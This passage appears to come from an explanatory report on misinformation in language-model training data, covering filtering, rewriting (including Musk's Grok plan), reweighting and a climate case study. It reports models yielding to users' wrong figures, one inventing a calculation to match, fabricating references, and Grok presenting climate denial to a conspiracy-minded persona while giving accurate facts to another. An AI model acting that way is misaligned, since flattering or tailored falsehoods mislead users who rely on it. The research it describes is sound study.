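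O'Brien and colleagues suggest why their filter worked when toxicity filters often disappoint. A model gets precise scientific knowledge from a small set of documents, but it can develop a general tendency such as rudeness without any particular set. Obscure falsehoods also come from few documents. If only three web pages give an invented date for a battle, a model that never reads them is very unlikely to produce that date.

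The comparison doesn't hold for common errors. A developer who filters out dangerous biology wants the model to be ignorant of it, but one who filters out false claims about vaccines wants the model to understand vaccines, so removing the whole subject would defeat the purpose. Deleting a false answer also doesn't supply the true one. A model that had read nothing about Australia's capital might still guess Sydney, as people do.

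### Who decides what is false?

Filtering out false text requires judgements that filtering by topic does not. Suppose that 2% of a million documents are false, and a classifier flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Removing the flagged documents deletes 18,000 false documents and 49,000 true ones, so 73% of the deleted documents are true. The false share of the remaining text falls from 2% to about 0.2%. Whether the filter is worth using depends on which true documents it removes.

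The true pages that a filter removes by mistake are unlikely to be a random selection. A page that refutes a myth has to mention it, so it resembles the pages that spread it. A classifier that looks for the claim could delete both, and the model would lose the text that explains why people believe the myth and where the argument for it fails. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar problem with removing toxic text, which made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

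A filter for false text can also remove correct ideas that are new, because they may look false. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so a filter based on medical opinion would have removed the first papers that attributed ulcers to a bacterium. On other questions, such as how a higher minimum wage affects employment, experts disagree, and the people building the filter would have to take a side. They could filter only on questions that are plainly settled, but that would leave much of the misleading text in place.

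Removing whole documents also discards accurate text. If each page makes 30 claims and each claim has a 2% chance of being false, about 45% of pages will contain at least one error. Deleting those pages would remove nearly half the corpus, even though most of the claims in them are true. Deleting only the false claims would keep more accurate text, but a person or a program would have to check every sentence.

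### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Rewriting avoids that waste, because it can correct one sentence and keep the other 29. It also handles popular myths better than deletion does, because it replaces the false claim with the true one. If an editor changed Sydney to Canberra in 60 passages about Australia's capital, a model that matched frequencies would learn the right answer from all of them. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, denials within the sentence worked far better than warning labels, which also favours changing the text itself.

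In June 2025, The Decoder reported that Elon Musk wanted xAI, his AI company, to use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. Musk expected the model's "advanced reasoning" to make this possible. If a model can find errors by comparing claims and checking calculations, it makes sense to do that work once and train on the corrected text, instead of hoping that later models will repeat it for every question.

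Grok learned from the uncorrected corpus, so where it has absorbed a myth, it may "correct" accurate pages to match. It would also make its mistakes consistently. Averaging can recover the truth from scattered errors, but if the rewriting model has learned one of them and applies it everywhere, every page will repeat it, and a later model will have no conflicting text from which to detect the error.

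xAI could reduce this risk by keeping the originals and letting the rewriting model change a claim only where an official record or a repeatable calculation supported the change. But such records and calculations cover only part of human knowledge, and Musk's plan wasn't limited to that part. He asked users of X, his social network, to submit "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". A claim's popularity with people who answer such a request is weak evidence that it is true.

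xAI's record gives critics a further reason for doubt. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, an employee changed Grok's instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Users could at least notice and report an altered instruction. An altered training corpus would be much harder to inspect, especially if the company didn't publish it.

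xAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten corpus or a comparison between models trained on the original and corrected text. Without such a comparison, even a more accurate Grok wouldn't show that the plan had worked, because developers change many other things between versions.

O'Brien and colleagues rewrote documents in the opposite direction, having Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert errors into scientific papers on biological threats. They hoped the misinformation would suppress the dangerous knowledge further. It didn't clearly help, and fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that rewriting each document separately produced falsehoods that didn't fit together. Accurate corrections should agree with each other, so this failure is weak evidence about Musk's plan, but it shows that rewriting at scale can have unintended effects.

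### Changing the balance of the text

Developers can also leave false text in place and give it less influence. Suppose 40 passages name Canberra as Australia's capital and 60 name Sydney. Deleting 40 of the Sydney passages would raise Canberra's share from 40% to 67%. Counting each Sydney passage at a third of its normal weight would have the same effect, and so would adding 80 new passages that name Canberra. A model that only matches frequencies would learn the same answer in each case.

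If a developer wrongly judges a page to be false, down-weighting still lets the model read it, while removal does not. Developers can also reweight whole sources, so nobody has to judge every claim. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving authoritative sources extra weight on sensitive subjects. For financial scams, it suggests keeping descriptions that have suitable context and removing extensive repetition. This is a sensible compromise, because repetition makes a falsehood the most common answer, while a few good descriptions are enough for the model to learn to recognise it.

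Weighting text by its source can still be crude. Ferentinos and colleagues give the example of down-weighting medical pages that rely on journals with little influence, which would reduce the influence of quack remedies but also of good research on rare diseases. They also acknowledge that outside fact-checking and careful curation are expensive.

Adding true text helps most where there is little of it. On an obscure subject, a few misleading pages may be all the training text there is, and deleting them would leave the model with nothing. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, adding the correct version of events more than halved belief in the labelled falsehoods but didn't eliminate it, so a few corrections may not be enough to counter a claim that appears thousands of times.

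Later training is usually cheaper than changing a pretraining corpus, and developers can aim it at known problems. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest giving a model deliberately misleading prompts and rewarding it for rejecting the false claims. Like reinforcement learning with an answer key, this mainly corrects the errors that someone has thought to include. Later training also may not undo all the damage. When Cho retrained the LLaMA 2 model that had been trained only on false answers, using correct ones, most of its scores recovered substantially, but it didn't reach the level of a model trained on correct answers from the start.

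## Must climate misinformation be removed for a model to understand climate?

Climate change is a useful test case for the arguments so far. Scientists have measured it for decades and agree on its main cause, but think tanks and bloggers have published much text disputing their findings. If models could get a subject right only after developers removed the false text, ordinary models should do badly on climate.

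"Understanding climate" can mean at least four abilities: recalling measurements, such as how warm a town is in July; explaining mechanisms, such as why carbon dioxide warms the air near the ground but cools the stratosphere; stating how certain a finding is; and recognising and answering false claims. False text doesn't harm these abilities equally. Hardly anyone spreads false July averages for small towns, so removing climate denial would do little to improve a model's recall of them. But reading some false claims probably helps a model answer them.

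### What contrarian texts claim

In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues collected 255,449 documents published by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs between 1998 and 2020. They sorted the contrarian claims into five families, with 27 sub-claims under those and 49 narrower claims under the sub-claims. They then trained a classifier on hand-labelled paragraphs and used it to classify about 4.6 million paragraphs.

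The families imply different answers to the same basic questions.

| Family of claims | Is the world warming? | Are people the main cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming isn't happening | No | No |
| People aren't causing it | Yes | No |
| The effects aren't bad | Usually yes | Either |
| The solutions won't work | Either | Either |
| Climate science and scientists are unreliable | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

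The first two families contradict each other, since warming that isn't happening can't have a natural cause. Whether such contradictions help a model depends on the question. Suppose 100 passages discuss the cause of recent warming, and 40 attribute it to human emissions, 25 to natural cycles, 20 to the sun and 15 to volcanoes. If a user asks for the main cause, a frequency-matching model at low temperature will name human emissions, the most common answer, because the false passages are split among three other causes. If the user asks whether people are the main cause, the same model may say no, because all 60 false passages imply that answer.

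Some of the claims also fit together. A writer can hold that the warming is natural, that scientists exaggerate it and that policies against it will ruin the economy. If scientists are dishonest, their measurements aren't evidence against the other claims. In Krestnikov's experiments, an excuse for each discrepancy was enough for a false rule to do as well as the true one.

Much of this text would be hard to filter by truth. After 2008, the think tanks wrote mostly about the shortcomings of climate solutions. In the second quarter of 2009, more than 40% of their contrarian claims were that climate policies are harmful. Whether a policy does more harm than good depends partly on values and forecasts. Coan and colleagues point out that some contrarian claims are true but misleadingly used, such as a report of cold weather offered as evidence against global warming. Others, such as doubts about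 carbon capture, appear in mainstream writing too.

The classifier found a contrarian claim in 515,005 paragraphs, about 11% of the total. Deleting all the documents would therefore discard about eight paragraphs without such a claim for every one with it. The collection has 174 million words, roughly 0.01% of a 2-trillion-token training corpus. As with poisoned documents, though, the collection's share of the text on each question matters more than its share of the corpus.

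### How well ordinary models do

The developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't tell how much climate denial got through their filters. But quality filters would probably keep a well-edited think tank report that denies climate change. The scores below are therefore some evidence of what models can learn without a clean corpus, although later training also shaped the answers. The three main tests date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the models tested.

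*EcoEval* (Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes) asked eight models 20 questions about simple facts, each with two possible answers, and every model got between 90% and 100% right. When the user stated the wrong answer as a belief, the average score fell only from 97% to 96%.

The models abandoned correct numbers more easily. The researchers asked for a figure while claiming to believe a wrong one, made by multiplying the right figure by −0.5, 0.5 or 2. The models moved towards the wrong figure in 11%, 32% and 19% of cases respectively, so they did so least often when it was absurd. Llama 4 Scout first answered correctly that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. When told the answer was 180, it invented a calculation to reach 180%. Since it had just given the right figure, it's hard to blame this failure on false text in training.

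The same models usually wrote misinformation when asked. They refused about a fifth of requests for false articles, papers and tweets denying climate change, and only Claude 4 Sonnet refused more than half. Removing denial from the training text probably wouldn't prevent this, because a model that has learned the right figure can easily make up a wrong one.

Explaining the science is a harder test. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, without web search, on questions that people had typed into a climate chatbot, on subjects from extreme weather to climate finance. The researchers compared the answers in pairs, using marking guides that climate scientists had checked, and turned the results into Elo scores, which rank competitors by whom they beat. They also included hybrid answers, which people had edited with the help of a weaker model.

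An automatic judge scored GPT-5 at 1150 and the hybrid answers at 945, which implies that GPT-5 would win about 77% of comparisons between them. Human experts preferred the hybrids, scoring them at 1015 and GPT-5 at 906, which implies that GPT-5 would win only about 35%. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that these experts had grown used to the style of Google's models, which had helped to write the hybrids. When senior climate scientists judged 72 of the disputed comparisons again, they leaned towards GPT-5, but the margins of error were more than 100 points either way.

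The judges agreed more about knowledge. The experts assessed four of the models, and both they and the automatic judge rated all four above the hybrid answers. However, the models hallucinated between 10% and 25% of their references. They had learned a good deal of climate science but often failed to give the correct source for a claim, which casts some doubt on the idea that they reached their conclusions by weighing sources.

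### Errors that denial doesn't explain

Language models also have difficulty recalling climate measurements. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land, without web search. They compared the answers with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The typical error (root-mean-square) ranged from 3.5°C for GPT-5 to 10.2°C for ClimateGPT, a model trained specially on climate text.

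GPT-5's typical error was 1.9°C below 500 metres and more than 11°C above 2,500 metres. When the researchers gave only coordinates, without the names of nearby places, errors rose by an average of 27% across the models tested both ways. We would expect both results if models learn local climates from descriptions of named places, which are scarce for high mountains.

The researchers also asked how much July temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96°C over land, close to the true figure of 1.05°C. But its estimates for individual places had almost no correlation with how much those places had actually warmed. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that, outside scientific publications, people rarely write about temperature trends at single locations.

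Denial of warming in the training text would push a model's global estimate towards zero, but GPT-5's estimate was only slightly low. Its main failure was on local trends, on which the training text probably contained little. Adding station records or descriptions of them would be more likely to help than deleting blogs that deny warming. GPT-5 seems to have learned the widely repeated conclusion that land has warmed by about a degree, but not many of the observations behind it.

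The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns many statements in its reports one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The level depends on the evidence and on how much experts agree. *ClimateX* (2023) uses these labels to test whether a model can tell how confident the experts are in each statement.

Testing a model on the IPCC's confidence labels is a good way to catch one that confuses common claims with certain ones. News reports may repeat a striking but uncertain projection thousands of times and rarely mention a well-established finding about ocean chemistry. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) uses the same labels and reports that too much reasoning makes a model's confidence less accurate. If so, a developer can't count on longer reasoning to fix this kind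 of error. A high score could also be the result of memorisation, because the IPCC's public reports print the confidence level beside the statement.

### Is the model only repeating the consensus?

Some critics of mainstream climate science think a model's agreement with scientists means very little. Joe Nalven argues this in a guest essay on climatologist Judith Curry's website. He writes that models cite a 99% consensus because the phrase is common in their training text, and that none of them has investigated the figure. He gave versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini four documents that challenge the mainstream view, and all three adopted the documents' position for the rest of the conversation.

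The claim about training text is largely right. If most climate text attributed warming to the sun, a base model's answers would too. But a common answer can also be correct. Scientists wrote much of the text about climate after examining measurements, so the text reflects those measurements even if the model never processed them directly. Nalven's argument shows that a model's agreement adds little to the scientists' case. It gives no reason to think the scientists are wrong, and he says he isn't trying to settle that question.

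His experiment can't show whether models weigh evidence. A careful reader might change their mind after reading four relevant documents, but so would a program that only continued whatever text it had last seen. To distinguish them, he would have needed a second set of documents with the same style and conclusion but obviously bad arguments. A model that weighed evidence should change its answers less after reading those. He also relied on the chatbots' explanations of their answers, and a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its training whether or not it is true.

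Nalven wants dissenting scientists to appear in training text in proportion to their presence in peer-reviewed literature. This is reasonable but might not have the effect he hopes for. If the 99% figure is even roughly right, a model that matched the literature would still give the mainstream answer.

A better test would use questions on which the evidence and the popular answer differ. Popular writing can exaggerate climate change as well as deny it, and a model that only repeats such writing should exaggerate too. Lechtenbörger and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models systematically overestimated climate damage compared with the IPCC's projections. This fits the idea that models repeat what is popular, and it suggests that removing only denial would not be enough.

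In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found what may be a related bias in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. They gave six models 702 passages, mostly German, from chronicles, newspapers and weather records written between 1500 and 2000, and asked them to rate how warm or cold the month had been for its time, from −3 to +3. On average, all six rated passages from before 1800 too cold and later ones too warm. The bias shifted toward warm by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. In one extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave +2.5 to a report of an ice jam in January 1942, when the correct rating was −3.

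Creanga and Dinu think the models' belief that the world has warmed overrode what the passages described. As support, they report that the trend hardly changed when they removed explicit dates and retested four of the models. But a fixed belief should make every century look too warm by about the same amount. The bias instead grew over time, which suggests that the models could still tell roughly how old a passage was, perhaps from its spelling, or that the later passages differed in some other way. The researchers had balanced warm, neutral and cold months before 1900 but not after, although they tried to correct for this. The year also explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors. The result gives reason to suspect that models apply a general belief where they should read the evidence, but it is far from proof.

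A researcher could test this more directly with an invented planet. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. The researcher would describe a planet where both layers had warmed and ask the model for the most likely cause. A model that used the readings would answer that the star had brightened, instead of repeating the usual answer of greenhouse gases. Its answer should then change if the researcher changed only the readings. This would show whether a model can weigh evidence in its prompt, but not whether it weighed evidence when it learned about the Earth.

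### Training models on false climate claims

Even if ordinary models do fairly well despite some false text, adding more could make them worse. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on false answers to questions about climate, then tried several ways to repair it. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the model's answers with a set of true claims and a set of false ones, and to judge whether the answers agreed with the claims, contradicted them or said something else.

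| Version of the model | Agreed with true claims | Contradicted true claims | Agreed with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned on false claims | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Repaired by retrieving true claims for the prompt | 59.4% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| Repaired by fine-tuning on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| Repaired by unlearning false claims | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |

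The unlearning method in the last row, gradient difference, raises the model's loss on the false claims while keeping it low on other text. It removed the most false answers but restored fewer true ones. None of the three repairs brought contradictions back to the original 6.4%, so correcting the model afterwards was less effective than never training it on the false claims.

The model sometimes replied that global warming was a hoax, which a user would notice. Other wrong answers would be easier to miss because they were calm and specific, such as that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993. On unrelated facts, the model's agreement with the correct answers fell by about seven percentage points. After reading the answers, Fore and colleagues attributed most of the change to style and concluded that the model had kept its general knowledge.

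The experiment is more extreme than pretraining because the fine-tuning text contained no true claims to offset the false ones. The labels are also imperfect. Part of the "true" set consisted of statements that annotators thought agreed that climate change is a serious concern, but such statements can still be inaccurate. The scores therefore partly measure the model's stance on climate change rather than its accuracy.

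Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained three models on each kind of text and asked each model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

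Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected text. The three runs varied widely, with claims in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Most of the claims came in response to prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of them.

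The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said 24 people had been arrested for arson led to false arrest claims in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the inflated figure of 183 but described the legal action correctly led to no such claims, although the models repeated the figure in 42% of answers. The models learned the false claim about arrests from the wording, even when the number was right, so correcting only the number would not have removed it.

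The number did matter for decisions that depended on it. The researchers asked each model how many people had been charged with lighting fires and checked whether its answer was above 50 or above 100. Between an early point in training and the end, the models trained on false posts went from saying 183 in 22 of 48 replies to saying it in 3. But their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because they gave other numbers that were also too high. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions, so much of the error didn't come from the posts. Models trained on corrected text made 48, which suggests that supplying the right account helped more than leaving the subject out. None of the final models gave the correct figure of 24.

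Neither experiment shows what removing climate denial from pretraining would do. Fore and colleagues used fine-tuning as a substitute because training a model of that size from scratch was too expensive, and Tian and Rizoiu started from a finished model. None of the climate studies described here pretrained matched models with and without climate denial. That comparison would need at least three versions of the same corpus, one with the denial left in, one with it replaced by unrelated text and one with it replaced by accurate climate text. With all three, researchers could separate the effect of removing denial from the effect of adding accurate text. They would also have to test the base models, because later training could hide a difference between them.

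### Why did Grok's climate answers change?

xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-known case of a commercial model moving away from the scientific consensus. In 2025, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok 3 whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, it cited official findings about the risks but set them against the arguments of people who play them down. Earlier versions of Grok had followed the consensus, as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still did. Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French nonprofit Data for Good, said that about 10% of Grok's answers contained misleading claims.

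Training text is one possible explanation. Scientific American reports that Grok draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common. But Musk has complained that the "woke mind virus" is hard to remove from Grok because "there is so much woke content on the internet". If he is right about the web, ordinary training text pushed Grok towards the mainstream view, and xAI would have had to do something else to move it away.

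In *What We're Up Against*, Branch quotes Dessler's speculation that Grok 3 "was specifically programmed" to present both sides. When a reporter asked Grok about the change, it replied that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. xAI didn't comment, and Grok's answer is weak evidence of the company's intent because Grok may have produced it from news stories or the wording of the question.

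Instructions can change Grok's answers without new training, as the altered prompt did in February 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). PolitiFact attributes Grok's later outbursts on other subjects to both its training material and its instructions. The public evidence suggests that later choices, rather than the training text, explain Grok's climate answers, but it doesn't establish this, because Grok 3 was a new model and its training text may have changed too.

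But its successor, Grok 4, answered all 20 simple climate questions correctly in Lechtenbörger and colleagues' tests and was among the models least likely to accept a user's wrong number. The researchers used the version that xAI offers to programmers and warn that such versions can answer differently from the public chatbots.

Grok's public chatbot could still give very different answers to different people. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes a test in which investigators introduced themselves to three chatbots as one of two characters. One trusted scientists and mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real and preferred online influencers. Neither introduction mentioned climate. The investigators then asked each chatbot the same seven questions.

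Grok gave the first character reasonable information and recommended climate scientists. It told the second that the climate crisis was uncertain, questioned whether someone was manipulating the data, and recommended known climate deniers as "truth-tellers". This resembles the truthful and untruthful personas that Joshi and colleagues describe, because a few sentences about the user changed what Grok presented as fact. The false claims may well have come from its training text or from posts it found on X, but it also had accurate information, which it gave to the first character.

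ChatGPT also named some climate deniers to the second character, but it stated the scientific consensus and warned that scientists dispute many of their claims. Meta AI gave both characters much the same information. Seven questions are too few to rank the three chatbots, but they show that a chatbot can have evidence that a user likes conspiracy theories without changing its account of climate science to suit that user.
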